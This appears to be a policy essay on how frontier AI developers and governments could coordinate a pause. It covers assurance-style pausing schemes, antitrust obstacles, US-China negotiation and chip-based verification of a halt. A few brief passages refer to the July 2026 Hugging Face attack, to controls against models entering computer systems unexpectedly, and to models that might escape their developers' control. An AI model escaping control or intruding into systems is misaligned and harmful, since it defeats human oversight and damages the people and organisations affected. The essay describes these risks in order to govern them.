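1. Developers or outside testers evaluate frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
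2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it. The developer also stops developing and deploying similar models, and publishes no related research.
3. The other developers learn of the failure and do the same with their own similar models and research.
4. Researchers analyse the dangerous capability and put precautions in place.
5. The developers resume work only once they have reached certain safety thresholds.

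A company that would have to pause alone after a bad result has reason to test lightly or hide the result. Under this arrangement, its rivals have to pause too, so it loses much less by testing honestly. But a rival that was about to release a model would have a strong reason to argue that its model was not "similar", so the scheme needs a precise definition of that word. Rivals might also learn from the notice that a capability is within reach, so the notice should describe the failed test and reveal as little as possible about how the developer trained the model.

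Alaga and Schuett discuss four versions. Under *voluntary pausing*, developers promise nothing and face only public pressure. Under a *pausing agreement*, they sign a contract with one another and pay an outside body to run the tests. With a *mutual auditor*, each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor and promises to pause if any developer's model fails. Under a *pausing requirement*, they must pause by law. Companies could add a four-of-five threshold to either contractual version.

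Since then, companies have tried parts of the scheme but not the shared promise to stop. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, announced an agreement to share information in March 2025, although Felstead found few public details about how it works. OpenAI and Anthropic also ran their own safety tests on each other's models that year. Both companies had already released those models, so the tests could not have stopped a dangerous one from reaching the public.

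The Hugging Face attack of July 2026 would have been an obvious trigger. OpenAI responded by pausing some of its training, roughly as the second step requires, but no rival had promised to do the same. The scheme would have required other developers with comparable agents to stop work on them until researchers had studied what went wrong.

OpenAI's charter contains an older promise that if a careful project sharing its values comes close to building AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, OpenAI will "stop competing with and start assisting this project". The charter gives a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger. Felstead points out that it does not define which projects qualify or how close they must be. The promise also depends on a rival nearing success, whereas a conditional commitment depends on rivals' restraint. OpenAI could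 keep its promise without the other project slowing down.

### What companies had agreed by December 2026

In *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Anthropic said a slowdown would need several laboratories in several countries to take part under verifiable terms. American companies could not meet this condition by themselves. Axios described Anthropic as the first frontier laboratory to call explicitly for a globally coordinated pause mechanism. But Anthropic's statement is not yet an assurance contract, because Anthropic named no companies, set no threshold and offered no text to sign. Nobody can tell which rival's signature would oblige it to stop.

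The employees' July petition, "Pacing the Frontier", asked for the means to slow down, not for a pause. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, the signatories wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for slowing down. A copy of the list posted by akrolsmir (2026) in *Pacing the Frontier* had 1,134 signatories on July 28, 267 of them anonymous. Anthropic employed 533 of the 1,134, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62.

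The signatories included Amodei, Pachocki and Meta AI's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, but signatories' comments show that they agreed on little. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, would prefer laboratories to design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government steps in. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not become excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote, "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race", as Axios reported.

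The petition is good evidence that many people inside the companies want the option of slowing down, but much weaker evidence that they would accept any particular limit. Employees' signatures also cannot bind their employers.

In September Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the AI developer SpaceXAI, joined Altman in supporting Amodei's call for pacing. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, responded without endorsing it, according to Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir*. He argued that AI companies already have a strong incentive to correct their models' behaviour, because consumers will never buy a dangerous product. That incentive is weaker when the harm falls on people who are not customers, as it did in July. His response suggests that Meta might refuse to sign a contract to stop, though nobody had offered it one at that point.

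Meta, Anthropic, Google, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on September 29. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes the accord's four layers of oversight. Each company monitors the capabilities and alignment of its models. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, and an outside auditor or evaluator checks it again. An independent board committee receives the reports and makes sure that managers fix any problems.

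CNA reported that the signatories set two deadlines at their December 3 meeting. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce how it will introduce controls to stop models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum standards for those controls. The companies also "will aim to" have their board committees review compliance by then, which is weaker wording than the rest.

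These milestones could provide part of what a coordinated pause needs. If the six companies hired the same auditor and promised to pause whenever it reported a dangerous model, they would have most of Alaga and Schuett's mutual-auditor version. However, according to Business Standard, the Accord does not establish a common auditor or testing method. The companies have said they will meet regularly to develop standards, but until they share some, each will find it hard to interpret an alarming result from another's auditor.

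### Why a pact to slow down may be illegal

The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade", which courts interpret as covering only unreasonable restraints. Courts treat some agreements between rivals, such as those to fix prices, divide up markets or restrict output, as illegal *per se*, without asking whether the agreement did any good. They judge most others under the *rule of reason*, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

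A pact to slow AI development could count as restricting output under antitrust law, because rivals would agree to produce fewer or less capable models than they would in competition. Holland & Knight, a law firm, expects the court's choice of legal test to decide the outcome. If a court treats the pact as a bare restriction on output, safety arguments are unlikely to save it.

In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected a safety argument from a society of professional engineers that had forbidden its members to compete on price. The society argued that such competition would make their work unsafe. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) recounts that the Court called this "nothing less than a frontal assault" on the basic policy of the antitrust laws. The Court also held that the rule of reason concerns a restraint's effect on competition, not whether competition is good for the public. AI companies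 could therefore have an agreement to stop judged under the rule of reason, the more lenient test, and still struggle to defend it on safety grounds.

David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that agreements to prevent catastrophic risk increase output and promote competition, according to Clubic. He believes that the doctrine of *ancillary restraints*, which allows limits on competition that support a legitimate joint project, protects such agreements from antitrust law. A catastrophe would destroy a lot of output, but a court would have to weigh that uncertain loss against an immediate and obvious reduction in new models.

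Courts have sometimes applied the rule of reason to output restrictions when rivals could not offer the product without cooperating. College football teams, for example, must agree on the size of the field and the number of players. Felstead thinks a mutual auditor with objective tests might support a similar argument. The comparison is weak in one respect, because AI companies can sell models without cooperating.

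| Version of coordinated pausing | What makes a developer pause | Antitrust risk, according to Felstead |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Public pressure | Little, because the developers have no agreement |
| Pausing agreement | A contract with other developers | Considerable, because a court may treat it as illegal per se |
| Mutual auditor | A contract with a shared auditor | Real, but with a better argument for the rule of reason |
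| Pausing requirement | A law or regulation | None from obeying the law |

An assurance contract among companies would be a pausing agreement, the riskiest of the four. It works because each promise visibly depends on the others, which also makes the agreement easy to prove in court. In criminal cases, the Justice Department regards the agreement itself as the offence, even if nobody has acted on it. Companies might therefore take a legal risk by signing, even if the contract never reached its threshold.

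How the companies describe their plan also affects their legal risk. John Bergmayer of Public Knowledge, a consumer group, told Clubic that the companies had limited their options by calling for a slowdown, when they could have emphasised joint work on safety procedures, with slower releases as a by-product. Holland & Knight similarly contrasts a promise to slow down together with a promise to invest in joint safety research while each company sets its own timetable. The second promise is legally safer, but it isn't a commitment to halt, because any company could keep developing AI at full speed without breaking it.

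On September 18, four consumers filed a class action in California over statements by Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that the companies illegally agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. They want an injunction and triple damages. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) found no leaked documents or confidential witnesses in the complaint, which describes the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". According to the Egyptian newspaper Shorouk, the plaintiffs also cite the July petition as an early sign of coordination and argue that a slowdown would give paying subscribers less for their money.

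The plaintiffs rely particularly on executives' own statements to argue that the companies knew the antitrust risk and went ahead. Amodei had written that some safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later, Altman said that OpenAI did not intend to wait for one. The following day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

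The plaintiffs still have to prove that the companies agreed to slow down, and proving that they worked together on safety would not be enough. Anthropic and OpenAI both released new models that month, which makes an agreement harder to prove. But the case, which CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* also covered, shows that companies can be sued over a slowdown before they have signed anything.

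### What protection exists and what a safe harbour would need

A *safe harbour* is a rule that protects specified conduct from legal liability. US law has partial safe harbours. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993, courts judge joint research ventures by the rule of reason, which considers their actual effects on competition. Ventures that notify the government can also limit damages to the actual loss instead of three times that amount. Felstead thinks the Act would probably cover companies designing and running safety tests together. But it excludes agreements that restrict how participants market or distribute products, so it may not cover a pause.

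Companies can also ask the Justice Department for a business review. The department may reply that it does not intend to sue, that it will sue, or that it declines to say. Felstead suggests AI companies may not have asked for one because a refusal to say would leave them more uncertain than before. Even a favourable reply states only the department's present intention and doesn't prevent lawsuits from consumers or state governments.

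Until December 2024, federal guidelines also contained "safety zones" for some collaborations. One covered research ventures that faced at least three independent rival efforts, and another covered groups with no more than 20% of the market. The guidelines would have been little help with a frontier halt even if the agencies had kept them, because an agreement that includes enough of the industry to make stopping worthwhile also worries competition authorities. In the example, four signatories out of five would leave only one independent rival.

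By October 2026, AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad antitrust exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. The Trump administration called this "moat-digging" (Koenig, 2026, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). David Sacks, co-chair of the president's council of science and technology advisers, accused Anthropic and OpenAI of using safety as a pretext for a cartel. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both more regulation and antitrust exemptions (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*).

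The two requests are compatible, since an exemption could cover the period before a law is ready. But the suspicion is reasonable, because companies at the frontier would protect their lead by agreeing on limits that mainly held back newcomers, even if they were sincerely worried about catastrophe.

Felstead proposes amending the 1993 Act to permit pauses that demonstrably reduce risk. Companies would have to agree on these pauses through a transparent, time-limited and reviewable process with narrowly defined triggers. Congress would have to make the change, because regulators' guidance cannot stop private lawsuits. The law should also keep banning companies from exchanging prices and dividing up customers. To answer the objection that this would be a cartel, the law could open the agreement to any developer on the same terms and leave companies below the limit free to catch up.

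A safe harbour should protect common minimum standards while leaving every company free to exceed them. The European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion after they worked together on technology to reduce emissions and then agreed not to do better than the law required. Roger Alford, a former deputy head of the US antitrust division, warned in Clubic that AI companies could face similar accusations if they collectively agreed not to introduce safety measures.

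The time limit is awkward for a halt, which has no fixed end date. Congress could let a regulator renew the protection, for example every six months, until the condition for resuming was met. The companies would then depend on each renewal, which a new administration might refuse.

More modest protection might be easier to get. The Law Reform Institute has drafted a bill that would let companies exchange information and assistance to prevent or reduce risks from frontier models. It follows an exemption that Congress created in 2015 for sharing information about cyber threats. The bill would probably cover the notice that one developer sends to others after a failed test, but not their promise to pause when they receive it. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act might cover more. It lets the president approve voluntary agreements between companies for national defence and gives participants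 a defence against antitrust claims. Felstead leaves its application to AI for future research, and using Section 708 would require a president who wanted the companies to slow down.

### Duties to investors

Directors would also have to justify a halt to their shareholders. Holland & Knight lists directors' fiduciary duties (care and loyalty owed to the company and its shareholders) among the legal risks of a pacing agreement. In Delaware, whose law governs many large American companies, courts rarely overrule directors who have informed themselves, acted in good faith and had no personal stake in the decision. A board could reasonably say a halt protects the company from ruinous lawsuits or a disaster that destroys its market. Its defense would be weaker if it said it was knowingly giving up shareholder value for the good of humanity.

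Anthropic and OpenAI are *public benefit corporations*, which gives them more freedom than ordinary corporations such as Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet. Directors of a public benefit corporation must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects.

An assurance contract would make it easier for a board to justify stopping. In the example, a company that stops alone goes from 0 to −3, while one that completes a group of four goes from 0 to 3, so directors can defend signing the contract on financial grounds. But directors may not knowingly make the company break the law, even for a good cause. If the contract violated the Sherman Act, shareholders could sue them. A safe harbour would therefore protect directors as well as companies.

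A stock-market listing adds to the pressure to keep developing. Clubic reports that Anthropic and OpenAI filed confidentially for listings in the summer of 2026, with valuations of $1 trillion or more. Anthropic's shares were trading by the end of November. A valuation that high depends on years of rapid growth. If the shares fell after a halt, investors might sue or try to replace the board, and employees whose pay includes shares might leave. The effects could reach well beyond the companies' own investors, since roughly 40% of the stock market is tied to expectations about AI, Axios estimates.

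Listed companies have to disclose more than private ones. In the United States, they generally have four business days to report a material agreement outside their ordinary business, even if it is still subject to conditions, so a listed company could hardly sign an assurance contract in secret and wait for others to join. The first to sign would face its investors' reaction while its rivals were still deciding, unless all the companies signed on the same day.

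## What would bring the United States, China and other states to agree

Even if American companies solved every legal problem with a joint halt, they could still have no commitment from Chinese developers. Only governments can bind all the relevant companies, and a government that expects to win the AI race has little reason to negotiate a halt.

The political scientist I. William Zartman argued in *Ripe for Resolution* (1985) and later work that warring parties start to negotiate seriously only when two perceptions coincide. Both sides must see themselves in a *mutually hurting stalemate*, which neither can escape by escalating and which is more painful than either wants to bear. Both must also see a *way out*, meaning that each believes a settlement is possible and the other side is willing to look for it, even if neither has a settlement in mind. Zartman called such a conflict "ripe".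 Ripeness lets talks begin, but they may still fail.

In El Salvador's civil war, the guerrillas launched a large offensive in November 1989 and occupied parts of the capital. The popular uprising they had hoped for never came, but the army could not keep them out. By April 1990 both sides had agreed to negotiate through the United Nations, and they signed a peace agreement in January 1992.

Critics object that ripeness is easiest to recognise after talks have succeeded. Zartman answered that one can look beforehand for leaders who say that the present course hurts and that they cannot win by continuing. By that test, the AI race was not ripe in early December 2026, mainly because there was no hurting stalemate. American leaders said they were winning. Chinese leaders said AI must stay under human control, but not that the race was doing them too much harm. Ripeness also requires a way out,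 which partly existed. The two governments were talking about AI and had agreed to warn each other of incidents, but neither had proposed a halt that the other could check.

### The American position

President Trump told the UN General Assembly on September 22 that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI (Roytburg 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). Two days later, before meeting President Xi Jinping in Washington, he posted that he wanted to leave "super intelligence", his administration's name for AI, exactly where it was, and added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the Department of Justice). On September 26 he said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes". He said the United States led China by a year or more, and that some people thought the lead was two years, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

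Trump's tone changed after he met Xi again in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day he announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" because the technology "may be too super". He gave no details or date, as KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) noted. By then AI had begun to cause him problems at home. Growing technical outages had led him to replace the White House cyber director, and voters from both parties had opposed unlimited building of data centres in the midterm elections. These problems may have made him more willing to talk, but they are far from a stalemate.

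Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the talks with China, accepts that AI carries shared risks. But he called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Greater fear of AI could make an official who thinks this way want to race harder.

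### The Chinese position

Xi said beside Trump at the White House on September 24 that both countries had the ability and responsibility to keep AI "always under human control". *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) reports that, according to China's account of their talks, Xi said the two sides could continue their dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI. On September 28, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called for a global system of AI governance with the UN at its centre and said China was ready to keep talking to the United States, according to the state news agency Xinhua.

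On November 16 a reporter asked Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning about an AI declaration that the United States had reportedly signed with nine other countries. She replied that nobody should draw lines by ideology or form closed, exclusive circles, according to the Chinese outlet Jiemian. In Shenzhen three days later, Xi again called for coordination against AI's safety risks. China has thus been more willing than Trump to speak of a shared danger, but its aim of keeping AI under human control doesn't commit it to any particular limit. Roytburg adds that Beijing can use this language to present itself as the responsible party while it asks for looser controls on American chips.

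Trump's accounts of Xi's views may be unreliable. He claimed in September that China shared his wish to leave AI alone, and that Xi seemed to like the term "super intelligence". China's foreign ministry said only that China respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*.

Some Chinese scholars are suspicious of a halt, particularly when an American company proposes one. In *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), five Fudan University researchers examine Anthropic's June call for a way to slow or pause frontier development. They note that Anthropic had filed to sell shares three days earlier, and suspect that the call also served to show investors how advanced the company's models were. They think a pause would make it harder for newcomers to compete and so prolong Anthropic's lead.

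They also doubt that a halt could work between states, because developers can train models covertly, no independent body exists to check them, and AI might go through several generations while diplomats negotiated. They believe no state is inclined to restrict its own capabilities, and warn that states could use a pause initiative to compete with each other. They cite a *Financial Times* report that Anthropic had placed six engineers at the National Security Agency, an American intelligence agency, to help it use the company's Mythos model and design offensive cyber operations.

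The danger can be real even if there is a commercial motive for warning about it. The researchers do not speak for the Chinese government, but their suspicions suggest that China might want a halt to include limits that visibly require the American leaders to give something up, and inspectors who do not answer to Washington.

### What the talks have produced

Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng held the first round of the AI dialogue in New York during the week of Xi's September visit. The United States proposed that each side notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security. By September 26 both governments had agreed to set up a channel for these notifications and to hold another round in November.

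On November 10, Bessent said the two sides would exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He wanted to prevent misunderstandings and did not mention slowing AI development. A week later, officials still had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out.

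The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that the next round would take place on November 27, but whether it did, and what it produced, remains unconfirmed. When Trump and Xi met on November 19, they promised joint guardrails and reached an unwritten understanding that people should take part in major military decisions. Joe Biden and Xi had agreed more narrowly in November 2024 that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, as Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* recalls. Neither government has explained how the new understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted on November 28.

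An incident channel would fall far short of a halt, but it could help create the missing half of ripeness. If each government learned that the other's models had also escaped their developers' control, it would have some evidence that the danger was mutual. Zartman found that a recent or narrowly avoided catastrophe often leads parties to recognize a shared danger. The attack on Hugging Face in July was too mild to have that effect. Waiting for a worse incident is a poor strategy, because the first one bad enough to frighten both governments might also be impossible to contain.

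### Who gains from freezing the present order

A government that is ahead and one that is behind will value the same halt differently. Suppose AI is worth 10 units, of which the leader now has 7 and the follower 3. A halt would freeze those shares. If they race instead, the leader expects to pull away and end with 9, while the follower expects to overtake and end with 6. Each bargains on its own forecast, though the two cannot both be right because they add up to 15 units, not 10.

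Each side also expects harm h from racing, so the leader will accept no less than 9 − h and the follower no less than 6 − h. These minimums add up to 15 − 2h. With only 10 units to share, a deal is possible only if that total is below 10, so h has to be above 2.5.

| Harm each expects from racing | Leader's minimum | Follower's minimum | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 5 | 13 | No deal is possible |
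| 2.75 | 6.25 | 3.25 | 9.5 | The follower rejects a plain freeze, but accepts if the leader gives it more than 0.25 |
| 4 | 5 | 2 | 7 | Both accept a plain freeze |

Compensation matters most in the middle case, where both governments are worried but the trailing one would still rather race than stay behind. Better information can help as much as greater fear. If the leader expected to end with 8 instead of 9, a deal would become possible once h passed 2.

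When the two sides' fears differ, a deal is possible only if the harms they expect add up to more than 5. Suppose the leader expects harm of 1 and the follower 4.5. The leader then demands at least 8, so the follower can keep no more than 2, less than it has today. Because the more frightened side has to concede more, every government has a reason to hide its fear. Trump's boasts and China's calm are therefore imperfect evidence of what either government privately believes.

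Who gains also depends on the form of the limit. Stopping each country where it is would preserve the leader's lead, while a common ceiling at the leader's present level would let the follower catch up. By Trump's estimate, that would take China a year or two. He complained in September that "they want to stop our progress because we're leading". The Fudan researchers worry instead that a pause would protect those already ahead. Both sides might more readily accept a ceiling just above the leader's level that rose only after both had passed inspection. The leader could still advance a little, and the follower would have the right to catch up.

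The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the battleship tonnage of the United States, Britain and Japan in the ratio 5:5:3. Japan had wanted 70% of the American tonnage and settled for 60%. In return, the United States and Britain promised not to build new fortifications on most of their islands in the western Pacific, which made Japan safer with a smaller fleet. American codebreakers had also read Tokyo's instructions to its negotiators, so the United States knew how low a ratio Japan would accept. Many Japanese officers resented the ratio, and in December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the treaty. An AI agreement could similarly offer the weaker side concessions on something other than models, but it might not last if that side came to see its position as humiliating.

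### What each side could be offered

The MIRI Technical Governance Team, part of the institute that drafted the treaty described earlier, suggests several ways to induce states to join. Members would get access to the coalition's supervised computing clusters for socially beneficial uses, and poorer members would also get technical help and money towards their costs. The coalition would fund jobs in safer research for people who used to develop frontier AI, to make them more expensive for rogue states to hire. States that stayed out would lose access to chips and chipmaking equipment, and members could ban imports of AI services from those states.

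During a halt, states could still share large benefits from existing AI. In an article on Plan A, Semafor argued that existing models could support years of innovation and growth if the world built enough data centres to run them. That would make a halt easier to accept for a government that wants AI mainly for its economy. It would do less to persuade one that wants a decisive military advantage.

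Joint safety research would be the easiest offer to make, since both countries would benefit from a method of keeping AI under control. The testing exchanges that Bessent described could be a start. They carry some risk, because a government that explains how it tests for a dangerous ability may reveal how advanced its own models are.

Chips are the most valuable thing the United States could offer China, and the hardest for Americans to agree on. Xi's main requests in September included looser export controls. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has favoured selling American chips to China, while Bessent is more hawkish. Trump said in November that he wanted to sell only "older chips", but warned that if Americans didn't sell them, the Chinese would "make them themselves". The best chip China can buy under licence is Nvidia's H200, from the company's second tier.

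People who would keep the controls, including Amodei, value them as bargaining power. They can also argue that chips sold for peaceful use could train a forbidden model. People who would trade the controls away reply that leverage has little value unless someone uses it, and that this leverage is shrinking. Bessent noted that China was ordering few H200s as it tried to build its own chips, though he thought it was probably many years behind. If the controls make China self-sufficient in chips, the United States will have less to offer in a future negotiation and inspectors will have a second supply chain to track.

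Both arguments have force, and they conflict less if the offer is rented computing instead of chips. A country that owns chips can use them for anything once it has expelled the inspectors. If it rents computing in a supervised data centre abroad, the supplier can watch what it runs and cut it off. But on November 16 the US Commerce Department limited Chinese access to advanced chips in overseas data centres. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that China would get nearly a third of its advanced computing from such rentals by the end of 2027, and another 7% from smuggled chips, according to The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*.

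The United States could offer to restore that access under supervision in return for a limit on training. China would worry about depending on a supplier that could cut it off for unrelated reasons. A recent precedent is the Commerce Department's June 12 order that Anthropic stop all foreigners, including its own foreign employees, from using its two newest models. Anthropic then withdrew the models from everyone. China would probably want some of the supervised chips on its own soil or in a neutral country, with agreed grounds for switching them off.

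China has its own leverage through minerals used in chips and weapons. Its commerce ministry condemned the November rules as a breach of the two leaders' understandings and threatened countermeasures, but on November 24 it extended its suspension of export curbs on gallium, germanium and antimony. Zhou Mi, a ministry researcher, said China was being patient but had "many options". He Weiwen, of the Center for China and Globalization, said in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) that Washington had to take concrete steps to undo the damage.

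The United States and China already trade restraint on one material for restraint on another, but they do it to preserve a tariff truce that expires in January. The results they announced in September and November don't tie chips or minerals to a limit on AI training. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Florida and could make that link there.

### States with little frontier AI

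A few states that build hardly any frontier models would have to join from the start, because they control the supply of chips. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures almost all the leading AI processors, and South Korean companies are among the few that supply the fast memory those processors need. MIRI's team thinks that if these states joined the United States and China, no outsider could realistically produce state-of-the-art AI chips. These states would also want something in return, since their companies could lose many orders in a halt.

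Most other states could benefit from a deal, but many distrust one made without them. In July 2026, China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. China presented the body to developing countries as a way to share AI. Pakistan, a founding member, warned the UN Security Council in September that safety measures must not become "instruments of denial of technology". Clement Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told the same meeting that the bigger danger was control of AI by a few companies and countries. When his company tried to defend itself in July, the safeguards on closed American models blocked its requests, so it used an open Chinese model.

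Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, states without nuclear weapons gave up the right to build them in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise that the nuclear powers would negotiate towards disarmament. Nearly every state joined, but many have complained ever since that the nuclear powers did not keep their side of the bargain. An AI agreement would invite the same complaint if the two leading countries kept their best models while everyone else had to stop at much weaker ones. Giving other countries supervised computing for medicine or farming would benefit them more immediately than a promise. Trump's threat to penalise American companies that build data centres abroad would make that computing harder to provide.

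A state outside the agreement could also become a haven. Developers could move there, researchers could follow higher pay, and a member could secretly place forbidden work with a friendly government. Companies there could undercut rivals that paid for compliance, and those rivals would lobby their own governments to stay out of the agreement. MIRI's team would therefore bar a member's citizens and companies from funding, equipping, teaching or carrying out banned research anywhere in the world.

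MIRI's team believes that an agreement could survive without universal membership as long as it controlled the chips, since a country with little computing power would need many years of better algorithms to make up the difference. That is plausible for a small state acting alone. The Fudan researchers object that thousands of startups, academic laboratories and open-source groups already advance the technology, and a country outside the agreement could use the improvements they publish. Monitoring outsiders would also cost the most at the beginning, when there are the most of them and the fewest members to share the work, so the team expects the United States and China to pay for much of the early monitoring.

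## How each side can check that the others have stopped

A government that stops training needs evidence that its rivals have stopped too, and most of that evidence is inside the rivals' data centres. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, splits the problem in two. Inspectors have to confirm that a party uses its declared chips as it says it does, and that it has no large collection of undeclared ones. In practice, a party would declare its chips, let others confirm the count, show what the chips are doing, and admit inspectors when the evidence was inconsistent.

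### Declaring chips and data centres

Each party first gives a joint inspection body a list of its AI chips and the buildings that house them. Companies already keep such records, so this step needs no new technology. The parties would probably keep the list confidential, because thieves and saboteurs could use it.

A party could leave chips off its list, so the others need their own way of finding them. *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence*, a blog post, suggests treating data centres of a gigawatt or more like declared nuclear sites, since satellites can see them and they give off a lot of heat. That would work for the cap the post proposes on the gigawatts of new data centres, but not for a low limit on training compute. Ten thousand H100s could pass MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in little more than a day, and they need only about 14 megawatts with cooling, a seventieth of a gigawatt.

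*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, an earlier MIRI report (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), proposes mainly tracking chips, because very few factories make them. A hidden data centre may be hard to find, and developers are getting better at spreading one training run over many sites. To track chips already sold, it proposes combining supply records, mandatory reporting, electricity use, intelligence work and tips from insiders.

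### Confirming the count

Suppose manufacturers' records show that a country has received a million H100s. The country declares 940,000 in service and shows inspectors 45,000 broken ones. That leaves 15,000 unaccounted for, or 1.5%, the same share that the AI Futures Project expects inspectors to miss under Plan A. Although that share is small, 15,000 H100s could reach MIRI's training limit in about 19 hours. For this reason, Scher and colleagues stress that the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips.

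Inspectors can check a random sample of the declared chips instead of every one. If 1% of the chips on a list were missing, checking the serial numbers of 300 would reveal at least one missing chip 95% of the time. If 0.1% were missing, it would take about 3,000 checks for the same chance. After the first count, cameras can show whether chips leave the building.

Governments could start on-site inspections now. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates them "currently deployable", though they are labour-intensive and cannot monitor a site continuously. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes on-site inspection as established but invasive, and rates video tours directed by an auditor as slightly less mature and less invasive. It also suggests practising these methods on exported chips, where they would be useful even without a halt agreement.

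A chip could also report its location by replying to signals from servers in known places. Nothing travels faster than light, so a reply within four milliseconds would prove that the chip was within 600 kilometres of the server. The inspection body could roughly locate the chip without entering the building. But the chip has to sign its replies with a secret key, and Scher and Thiergart think today's chips probably need better protection before anyone could trust those signatures.

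### Establishing what the chips are doing

A halt that lets companies keep selling their existing models leaves most chips running, so inspectors have to tell permitted work from forbidden training. The usual proposal is *compute accounting*, in which a data centre keeps a register of its jobs, inspectors verify as much of it as they can, and the unverified remainder has to be too small to hide a violation.

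The lower the limit on training runs, the smaller the share of a data centre's work a forbidden run would take up. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 11,700 H100-days, according to the figures in MIRI's draft. A data centre with 20,000 H100s supplies 600,000 chip-days in a 30-day month, so a forbidden run of that size would use less than 2% of them, and inspectors would have to account for more than 98% to rule it out. If the limit were 45 times higher, at the size of the model in the first section's example, a violation would use 88% of the month's chip-days and a much rougher check would be enough. A low limit is therefore much harder to verify, although it is safer if everybody keeps to it.

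Inspectors could check the register by rerunning a sample of the jobs. If the same code and data produce the same result, the entry is probably true. The rerun has to happen in a data centre that both sides trust not to leak the code, and Scher and Thiergart call this "a tall order". Inspectors could also use power meters and other sensors to check whether the declared jobs account for the electricity the site has used.

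Limiting the connections between chips could reduce how much inspectors need to know. Many chips training one model together must repeatedly exchange corrections for all its parameters. For a model with 500 billion parameters, each exchange can come to about a terabyte. A link that carries ten megabytes a second could deliver more than two million tokens of text a second to customers, but a single exchange would take over a day, and training requires many thousands of them. Scher and Thiergart give the example of groups of 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones to chips outside it. Inspectors would need physical access but would not have to see any code. However, a single group of 128 H100s could reach MIRI's limit in about three months, so groups of that size would still need regular checks. Training methods that exchange less data would also weaken the restriction.

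A more ambitious design, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG), attaches a secure processor to each AI chip. The processor could save snapshots of the chip's memory, compare them with the declared job, and control which other chips it may connect to. A tamper-proof case would destroy the chip if someone tried to open it. Each side would have to trust that the other had not built a backdoor into the processor. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes avoiding that problem by recording all traffic in and out of a cluster for later analysis.

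These methods concern training. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), a MIRI workshop paper that calls its ideas preliminary, also considers halting dangerous deployment. To verify such a halt, inspectors would have to know about every running copy of a model. Scher and Thiergart think one promising approach is to keep the weights from ever leaving a closely watched data centre.

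### Investigating doubts

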